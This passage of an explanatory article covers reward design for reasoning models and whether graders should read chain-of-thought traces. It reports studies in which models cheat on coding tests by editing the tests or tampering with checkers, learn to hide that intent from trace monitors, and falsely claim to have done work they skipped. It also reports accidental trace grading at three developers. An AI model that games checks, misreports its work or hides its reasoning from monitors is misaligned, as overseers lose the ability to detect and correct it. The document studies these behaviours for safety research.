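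This stage raised AlpacaEval by 25 points and Arena-Hard, another chat test, from 75.6% to 92.3%. The Arena-Hard result is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when V3 judged the preference pairs, so the reward and the test both relied on a language model's answer to much the same question. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, provides better evidence. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for style, although this doesn't show how much the last 400 steps contributed.

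Guo and colleagues call the gains in maths and code at this stage marginal. The AIME results fit that description, but R1's rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The published results don't separate the first 1,300 steps from the last 400, so the rise could have come entirely from the checkers.

### When a preference outvotes a right answer

Other developers do add different scores for the same attempt. The general form is a weighted sum:

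$$R(x,z,y) = \sum_k w_k\, R_k(x,z,y)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* the trace, *y* the final answer and *w_k* the weight of score *k*. Any of the scores may ignore the trace. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a reward model's preference score *P* has weight *w*. A wrong attempt then beats a right one if:

$$w\,(P_{\text{wrong}} - P_{\text{right}}) > 1$$

In the pens example, suppose the reward model gives 1 to the plain answers after Traces A and C, 2 to a slightly friendlier answer after B, and 5 to D's warm, detailed explanation of why twelve pens cost £24. The last three columns show each trace's advantage in GRPO's group comparison. The final column uses the product of the two scores instead of their sum.

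| Trace | Accuracy | Preference | Sum, *w* = 0.2 | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 1 | 1 | +0.55 | −0.17 | +0.30 |
| B: senseless, right | 1 | 2 | +0.99 | +0.51 | +1.51 |
| C: one slip, wrong | 0 | 1 | −1.65 | −1.52 | −0.90 |
| D: misread, wrong | 0 | 5 | +0.11 | +1.18 | −0.90 |

With a weight of 0.5, training reinforces D's mistake most strongly and discourages the one sound trace with a right answer. With a weight of 0.2, both right answers score higher than D, but training still makes D slightly more likely. Training reinforces any attempt that scores above the group's average, even a wrong one, and C's low score pulls that average down.

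The risk that another score will outweigh correctness depends on the range of the scores as well as their weights. DeepSeek's language reward runs from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer in perfect English can at best tie with a right answer written entirely in the wrong language. A reward model's scores have no such limit. In the supplement's plot of the reward hacking run, the axis for the helpfulness score runs from 3 to 5, a range twice as wide as the gap in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

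A tiny weight isn't always safe either, because when every attempt in a group is right, the preference score decides the whole update.

### Gates and stages

The product in the last column acts as a gate. A wrong answer gets zero reward, however pleasant it is, so preferences only rank the right answers. Wang and colleagues used this kind of gate in their combined reward for graders.

If every attempt is wrong, a gate scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing, even if some were close. Preference scores also need a scale that starts at 0. Otherwise, a reward model can give a right answer −1, and the product would rank it below a wrong answer, which scores 0. The gate in the table is only as reliable as its accuracy check, so Trace B benefits most.

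DeepSeek's filters admitted a trace to a fine-tuning set only if it was both correct and readable. A single checker can also either require every condition to be met or give partial credit. *Olmo 3* reports trying two rewards for code, one equal to the share of tests passed and one that is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 from the first and 0 from the second.

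Training in stages avoids weighting or multiplying the scores, but the number of steps in each stage then determines how much its scores influence the model. DeepSeek limited the influence of its reward models by stopping after 400 steps. A later stage can also undo the effects of an earlier one.

Some developers avoid the problem by training only on requests that a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this restriction as the reason for not using a reward model, and adds that a reward model's noise "could dominate the gradient signal". Developers can't restrict training this way if the model also has to write poems or give advice.

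### Olmo 3: preferences before the checkers

The Allen Institute used a different order of stages to train Olmo 3 Think, whose data and code are public. It first fine-tuned the smaller version, which has 7 billion weights, on about 2.27 million examples, mostly with traces from QwQ-32B and R1. For part of the code data, it had QwQ-32B write up to 16 solutions per problem and removed those that failed tests generated by GPT-4.1.

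The preference stage came next and used DPO on 200,000 pairs of outputs, including their traces. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred output in each pair and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. No person or grader compared the outputs. The filters on the preferred outputs check for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers but not for mistakes, so a preferred output can be wrong.

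The contrast between winners and losers mattered more than the quality of the winners. Fine-tuning an early 7-billion-weight version on the winners alone lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In another comparison on the same tests, the average after reinforcement learning was 71.9 without the preference stage and 74.1 with it. These were single runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

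Reinforcement learning came last, with 104,869 prompts. Maths and precise instructions made up 29% each, code 22% and general chat 20%. One program compared maths answers with known ones, another ran tests on code, and a third gave a reward of 1 only if a response met every constraint in the instructions. For chat, Qwen3-32B gave a score between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. As with R1, each prompt had one kind of reward. Because chat scores can't exceed 1, a chat reply can't score higher than a correct maths answer.

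The developers trained the 32-billion-weight version for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps for a release called Olmo 3.1.

| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| After preference pairs | 70.7% | 78.6% |
| After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| After 2,300 steps | 78.1% | 69.1% |

Maths improved throughout, but the long final stage erased the whole gain in chat scores from the preference pairs. R1 used its preference rewards at the end and finished with its best chat scores. Chat scores don't always fall when preference training comes earlier, though. The smaller Olmo model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6% to 52.1%.

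Mixing several kinds of prompt seems to help. When the developers trained a model only on precise instructions, it got better at following them but worse at chat. A model trained on the full mixture followed instructions about as well and kept its chat score. Rewards during training were lower with the mixture than with one kind of prompt, but test results were no worse. The developers suggest that mixing makes it harder for the model to exploit any one reward.

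### DeepSeek-V4: specialists first, then a merger

DeepSeek has since stopped training one model on mixed rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights and a smaller version. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as maths, code, computer tasks and following instructions. It fine-tunes each specialist, then trains it using GRPO with rewards for its own area. Specialists for different levels of reasoning effort get different length penalties.

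Rules and tests still score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with a grader that follows written criteria. The grader is the model being trained, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. However, a model that grades its own work could overlook its habitual mistakes.

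To merge the specialists, DeepSeek has a new model write its own attempts and trains it to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. With *π_i* for specialist *i* and *w_i* for its weight, training makes this quantity small:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

*D*_KL is the measure of distance used in the KL penalty. It is large when the new model favours a token that the specialist considers unlikely. Suppose the new model has written "12" in the pens problem and gives a probability of 0.7 to a division sign and 0.3 to a minus sign, while the maths specialist gives 0.99 and 0.01. The distance is then:

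$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.99} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 0.78$$

Training lowers it by making the minus sign less likely. This discourages Trace B at the point where it goes wrong, even though its final answer is right. But the correction depends on the specialist's accuracy. If checkers had taught the maths specialist to subtract here, the new model would learn to subtract too.

DeepSeek's V4 returns to a weighted sum, but uses it to combine more than ten whole models instead of scores. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, but gives no figures to support the claim. It also doesn't report dataset sizes or the number of training steps, so V4's recipe is much harder to reproduce than Olmo 3's or even R1's.

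| | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of traces | R1-Zero, then an intermediate R1; V3 for some general requests | Mostly QwQ-32B and R1 | Specialised data for each area, then the new model's own attempts |
| Checkers | Known answers, code tests, format and language rules | Known answers, code tests, instruction constraints | Rules and tests |
| Preference signal | Reward model trained on V3's judgements; safety model | Larger model's output preferred to a smaller one's; Qwen3-32B as grader for chat | The model itself as grader, with written criteria |
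| Is the trace scored? | By the format, language and safety rewards, but not for helpfulness | In the preference pairs | Token by token, against the specialists |

Two entries in the last row need qualification. Olmo 3's chat grader receives "the response", which could mean the final answer or the whole output, but readers can check this in the released code. DeepSeek writes that V4's grader evaluates "trajectories". The theoretical paper *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) cites DeepSeek's 2026 work as an example of scoring the whole output, including the reasoning.

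## Whether graders read the reasoning, and what happens when they do

DeepSeek's safety model read R1's traces as well as its answers, while the helpfulness model read only the answers. Developers disagree about which policy is better. Grading the trace can reward sound reasoning and remove harmful text, but it may also teach the model to leave out things its developers would want to know.

### The case for each side

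The main reason to score the reasoning, with step scores or checklist scores, is to catch traces like Trace B, which reach the right answer by accident.

The 2025 OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) lists some more practical motives for grading traces. A company that shows traces to users needs the traces to follow its usage policies, and a model may write out dangerous chemistry in its trace before refusing to help. Shorter traces also cost less. And if a trace reveals a plan to cheat, penalising the plan might prevent the cheating.

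The case against scoring traces is that it could make them less useful as evidence. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models while it trained on coding tasks. The model had found two ways to skip the tests, and the team could count the cases afterwards with a simple text search. The monitor caught 60% of them when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the traces. Rewarding harmless-looking traces could remove this advantage, which depends on the model writing down what it is about to do.

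Baker and colleagues argue that some training should grade only outcomes, so that the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look better. This complicates the older argument that grading a model's reasoning steps is safer than grading its results.

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a widely read commentary on their paper, argues that developers must never train on what a monitor finds in the trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more mildly recommends that developers prefer not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, however, tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while accepting that this also partly selects for misbehaviour that the signs miss.

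### Deliberative alignment

One design tries to teach a model how to reason about safety without grading its traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about its safety policies:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related requests along with the relevant policy text, and writes traces and answers that refer to the policy.
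3. A reward model that can read the policies filters these examples, and OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts.
4. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the policies and reason about them unprompted.
5. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's new attempts.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says that in the last step the reward model receives only the request and the final answer. It says this is because a model penalised for "bad thoughts" may hide them and act on them anyway.

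Fine-tuning in the fourth step still supervises the traces closely, because it trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The method hides them from the grader only after this step. OpenAI found that o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much hiding the traces helped or hurt.

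A grader who can't see the trace can't check what an answer claims about how the model reached it. Halstead and Westover tested such claims by asking OpenAI models to run a short program by hand, without skipping anything, and then to report whether they had skipped any steps. The program looks for factors of 6,340,427, which takes up to about 2,500 trial divisions. The models typically took shortcuts and decided that the number was prime (it is 1,861 × 3,407), and they often claimed to have done all the work.

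Halstead and Westover compared o1 with o1-preview, which they say hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. They used five versions of the request with about 30 attempts each. Added up, their counts show false claims in 123 of 150 attempts by o1 and 61 of 151 by o1-preview. o1 admitted to skipping steps three times and o1-preview 60 times. (Their text also quotes much lower rates, 27% and 6.7%, which don't match these counts.)

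Grading without the trace would encourage this, because a claim to have followed the instructions looks better than an admission that they weren't followed. But Halstead and Westover acknowledge that the two models may also differ in other training. They also consider the possibility that a model might take a request for thousands of manual divisions as an invitation to pretend, because the request is so unreasonable.

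### Penalising bad intentions

Baker and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a trace monitor to the reward. They trained a model, less capable than OpenAI's best, to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. They instructed the model not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They could measure cheating without reading the trace. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after a program undid the model's changes to the tests.

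With an ordinary reward for passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, and its traces openly described the cheating. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all the cheating.

In a second run, an attempt earned the reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the model from the first run. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by the end of training the monitor detected almost none of the cheating.

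GRPO's group comparison helps explain both the improvement and the problem. Suppose a group contains an honest success, an honest failure and two cheating attempts, only one of which mentions the plan to cheat in its trace.

| Attempt | Reward for tests | Advantage | Reward with monitor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |
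| Cheat, mentioned in the trace | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Cheat, not mentioned | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |

With the monitor added, training discourages cheating that the model mentions in its reasoning, instead of encouraging it, and encourages honest success more strongly. The model improves if it mentions nearly all its cheating, as it did early on. But training also encourages unmentioned cheating more strongly, by the same amount as honest success, and the reward can't distinguish the two.

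The team in this experiment could have stopped training while the penalty was still helping, because it had a separate measure of cheating. Developers don't usually have one, which is why they want a monitor.

The team also tried using the monitor only after training, letting the model retry each problem up to 32 times until an attempt passed the monitor. Early in training, the model trained with the penalty gave more honest solutions than the ordinary model, and no more cheating ones. From about a quarter of the way through, the model trained with the penalty got many more cheating solutions past the monitor, while the ordinary model's rate stayed low. But by the middle of training, the ordinary model often failed to produce any solution that passed the monitor.

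OpenAI's short announcement of the study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), stresses that penalised models hide their intent, but also notes that training on traces directly may improve performance in the short run. That gain makes the penalty tempting. The cheats in this experiment were very simple, and Baker and colleagues think a model may need to reason openly to carry out more complicated ones, at least for now.

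All of this can happen without a model deliberately censoring itself, which current models seem bad at. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their traces, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. One Olmo 3 model's compliance rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI finds this reassuring, but adds that direct training pressure on traces could still make them less informative, even if models can't change them on request.

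### Spillover from the answer to the trace

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it, because a penalty on the final answer can change the trace as well. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small experiment.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, was trained on puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. In one puzzle, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and is told which of them set off a detector. It then has to work out whether a new object would set it off. The model writes a trace, then an answer with a short explanation. The reward combined a score for the right answer with a penalty for each use of the word "detector" in the final output, up to a limit. Uses of the word in the trace weren't penalized.

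Use of "detector" fell in the trace too, in some runs to zero. The researchers propose two mechanisms. One is that the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid a word in its answers may avoid it everywhere. The other is that the answer depends on the trace. Suppose the answer mentions the detector 80% of the time when the trace does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If an answer loses one point for mentioning it, traces with the word lose 0.8 points on average and traces without it lose 0.2. Training then favours traces without the word, even though the grader never reads the traces.

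This second effect arises because the policy gradient applies the whole reward to the trace as well as the answer. Write *g_z* and *g_y* for the directions that make the trace and the final answer more likely, and split the reward into *r*_task for solving the puzzle and a negative *r*_penalty for using the word. One of the researchers suggests applying the penalty only to the answer:

$$r_{\text{task}}\, g_z + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\, g_y$$

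The trace is then rewarded only for success at the task. This wouldn't prevent the first mechanism, because *g_y* still changes weights that the model uses to write traces. To prevent it, the team tried separate models for the trace and the answer. This sometimes kept "detector" in the trace, but the results varied a lot between runs. It also needs up to twice the computation of a single model.

Training can suppress a single word just by making it less likely everywhere, so the team tried a harder test. They gave the model a puzzle it could pass only by tampering with the program that checked its answer or by reading the stored answer. A GPT-4.1-mini grader penalised outputs that mentioned reading the checking program. The traces also came to mention this less often, although the model still read the program.

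Rohin Shah, a researcher who commented on the results, listed several reasons for caution. The cheat took little or no reasoning, the model practised a single task, every success required cheating, and the researchers had designed the reward to cause this effect. The penalty also lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. One of the researchers replied that a run four times as long reached 87%, with even less mention of the checking program in the traces.

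Other readers expected the effect to be weaker in larger models, which may distinguish more clearly between thinking and answering. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* covers only one small model. That model dropped words it didn't need, but the paper gives no evidence that it learned to reason in a secret code.

Other parts of training can affect the trace in similar ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The traces stopped matching what the model did only in the run with a KL penalty. This penalty usually applies to every token, including those in the trace, so it pulls the trace towards what an earlier copy of the model would have written. The result is preliminary because it comes from only two runs.

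Baker and colleagues point out more indirect pressures. If users choose between two answers after seeing summaries of the traces, their choices may reward traces that summarise well. If developers repair only the faulty tasks that a trace monitor flags, the remaining faulty tasks are those where the model can cheat without mentioning it in the trace.

### Accidents at three companies

In 2026, three leading developers disclosed that graders had read traces by mistake during training.

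| Developer | Affected training | Extent | Measured effect on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | None published |
| OpenAI | Several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts | No clear change |
| Google | A small run, not part of any released model | No figure given | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

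Anthropic disclosed in an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview that the code that calculates rewards had access to the traces by mistake in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how the model reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing things down. Some fine-tuning data had also gone through filters that had access to the traces.

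In one test in Anthropic's report, the model did just as well on maths problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so its choice of words carried no hidden useful information. The test can't detect omissions, though, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies instead on the weaker claim that a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing about it.

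Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier Anthropic error of the same kind, which affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, estimates that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, the chance is at most 1%.

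Google's case is the only one with a measured effect. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's traces, and Google later analysed the effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The traces used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

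Together, these figures show that the traces had become more misleading. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means it took 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its traces would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total had risen by 26%.

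In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the traces, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although two small runs aren't enough to show how strong the effect would be in a full-scale model. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their traces. Dragan and Popa (2026) announced the company's wider safety findings for that model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

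### Did the exposed traces change any scores?

A grader can receive a trace and ignore it. One reader of Redwood's post on Anthropic objected that this is probably what happened with Mythos Preview. If the task is to fill in a spreadsheet, the reward depends on whether the cells are right, and a program can check them without using the model's reasoning. If the grader did ignore the traces, exposing them was careless but did no harm.

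The reply was that many graders look at more than the result. A developer may give a grader general rules of good conduct along with the task, and a grader with those rules would mark down a trace in which the model says it plans to cheat. Even a grader that only judges whether the model completed the task might mark it down, since the plan suggests that the result isn't genuine.

Anthropic's description partly supports the reply. Anthropic says that preference models saw the traces in some cases, and that this "would have applied some supervision" to them. A preference model's score can depend on anything in the text, unlike the score from a program that compares cells. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the affected episodes had a preference model, so the 8% is an upper limit on the share in which the trace could have changed the score.

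Redwood suggests that a developer test whether the trace affects the score by taking a finished attempt, altering only the trace, and grading it again. Scores from language model graders vary a little from one reading to the next, so the developer has to look for changes larger than this variation. Anthropic has published no such comparison for the affected tasks.

### What OpenAI's checks can and can't rule out

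OpenAI built a system that scans training runs for graders with access to reasoning traces, and found that it had given some graders this access by mistake. It then checked whether the mistake had done damage and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that conclusion. Redwood saw a draft before publication, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

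OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the affected graders access to the traces made no easily measured difference to the scores they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same during the affected training. These scores measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its trace. OpenAI repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant and got a similar monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

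Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence. It rules out a large effect on traces in general, which had been a real possibility. The review's author writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the error had caused.

A small effect on rare statements could still have gone unnoticed. Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the score only for those traces. The model learns to stop mentioning the wish but still has it. The monitorability score stays the same because the rest of the trace hasn't changed. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed this or some other worrying statement.

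OpenAI's test of the graders isn't sensitive enough to rule this out. In the test, graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the trace would be hard to detect. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to publish the average change in score caused by the trace, divided by the normal spread of scores.

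Outsiders can't tell whether such weak pressure could change a model at all, because OpenAI keeps the true scale of its training secret. In Redwood's example, 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts are penalised, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood's text gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too many.) If training involved about ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the penalised traces would contain about 150 million. Redwood argues that even a tiny fraction of a leading company's training can exceed the total in most academic experiments on this question, though the corrected figure weakens this argument.

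OpenAI ran experiments in which graders deliberately scored traces for certain properties, such as sounding confident. The training wasn't enough to change those properties, even though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties tested. A habit of occasionally mentioning bad intentions might disappear faster, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly.

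Redwood says the evidence looks very reasonable if one assumes that the unpublished details support OpenAI, but isn't convincing at all if one suspects selective reporting. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the hypothetical example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

Even in that example, the traces would keep some value, because a model that tried to do something harmful and complicated would probably still have to reason about it in its trace, where a monitor could catch it. But researchers would lose earlier warning signs, the passing remarks that might have led them to investigate the model's aims before it acted on them.

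### Habits passed on to later models

An error in one model's training can also affect its successors. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can copy traces that leave things out even if no grader reads the new model's own traces. Fixing the grading code doesn't correct the traces the company has already collected. Anthropic also used transcripts from earlier models to fine-tune Mythos Preview, though it doesn't say whether they came from the affected models.

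Redwood thinks this inheritance and spillover could each matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of a small share of traces, so it warns activists and company staff against focusing only on keeping graders away from traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He guesses that accidental grading explains only part of this, and that the main cause is that the models don't separate thinking from answering clearly enough, so training on the answers also shapes the thinking.

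A reader of Redwood's review added that training on copied traces could cause problems even if the original traces were candid. Fine-tuning on neat, well-behaved examples may teach a model that its trace should look that way. The same concern applies to the many open collections built from DeepSeek-R1. Editors, a language reward and a safety model had shaped its traces before other groups copied them.

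## Whether rewarded traces contain sound reasoning

A rewarded trace has passed the developer's test, which often covers only the final answer. Experiments since 2025 show that models can learn a lot from traces with wrong or even irrelevant content, and that some models improve when the reward is random. Other evidence suggests that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common. These results depend heavily on what the model could already do.

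### Copying the shape of an argument

The s1 and OpenThoughts collections worked even though many of their traces had wrong or unchecked answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces to find out what a model learns from them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 long traces, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. When they used only traces with wrong answers, accuracy was just 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Removing typical reasoning words, such as "wait", also did little harm, but shuffling or deleting whole steps did much more harm.

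The model therefore seems to learn mainly how a long solution proceeds, with its attempts, checks and changes of direction. This doesn't mean the content is worthless, since a trace with a wrong answer can be sound almost to the end, as Trace C is, and Qwen2.5 had already learned plenty of maths before training on these examples.

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line. Models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid trace. Other models were trained on traces that belonged to different, unrelated mazes. They did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

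A trace can help without being meaningful, at least in a small model on a narrow task. The maze models had thousands of chances to learn some use for the extra tokens, whatever the tokens appeared to mean. LaMDA had never been trained to use dots, which could explain why a row of them in place of the reasoning barely helped in the 2022 experiment.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how habits in the trace affect reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given integers to reach a target. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. When the team fine-tuned Llama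 on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked about as well as correct ones if they contained the habits.

These are good habits, so the result is partly reassuring. But a model can write "let me check" and then check badly, and counting the habits doesn't show whether the check was sound.

### Random rewards

If a model improves because its reward picks out good reasoning, a random reward shouldn't help. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. A contributor to the study lists the gains on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

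| What earns the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
| The correct answer, training on one example only | 21.4 |
| A wrong answer | 21.2 |
| A box around the answer | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

Rewarding only wrong answers gave 86% of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Other open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, didn't show this pattern.

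The basic policy gradient can't explain the gain from chance. If the reward *r* has no connection with the attempt *o*, the average update splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = 0$$

The second factor is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Individual updates still move the model, but on average they don't push it any particular way.

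Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. This limit affects rare and common tokens differently, so even random updates can favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its traces without running it, and its answers are more often correct when they include such code. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

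*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. The study therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems to test three bad rewards: a coin flip, a reward for any wrong answer, and a reward for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems.

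Later work hasn't settled how much each explanation contributes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. That is a strong assumption, because the model may have learned to solve some of them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Both explanations could be right, since reducing variety could make both memorised answers and a useful coding habit more common.

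This weakens a good deal of published evidence, because many experiments on reinforcement learning, including DAPO and *Stop Summation*, start from Qwen2.5 models. A higher maths score for such a model doesn't by itself show that the reward taught it anything. A comparison with a random reward would help, as would a test on problems written after the model was trained.

### New abilities or old ones made likelier

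Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that even correct rewards mostly strengthen what a model can already do. They used pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches the right answer, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

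Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning paths the trained models used, and that the range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on. Six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, however, could give a student model reasoning patterns it had lacked. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *The Invisible Leash?* that the base model's range of outputs may constrain reinforcement learning.

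A weakness of pass@*k* is that it counts Trace B as a success. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced pass@*k* with CoT-pass@*k*, which requires at least one attempt to have both a right answer and a sound trace. A small DeepSeek reasoning model judged the traces. By this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with many attempts.

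They also explain why a reward for answers can favour sound reasoning. Let *s* be the share of attempts with a sound trace, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. The average reward is *s*α + (1 − *s*)β. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a sound trace is therefore:

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

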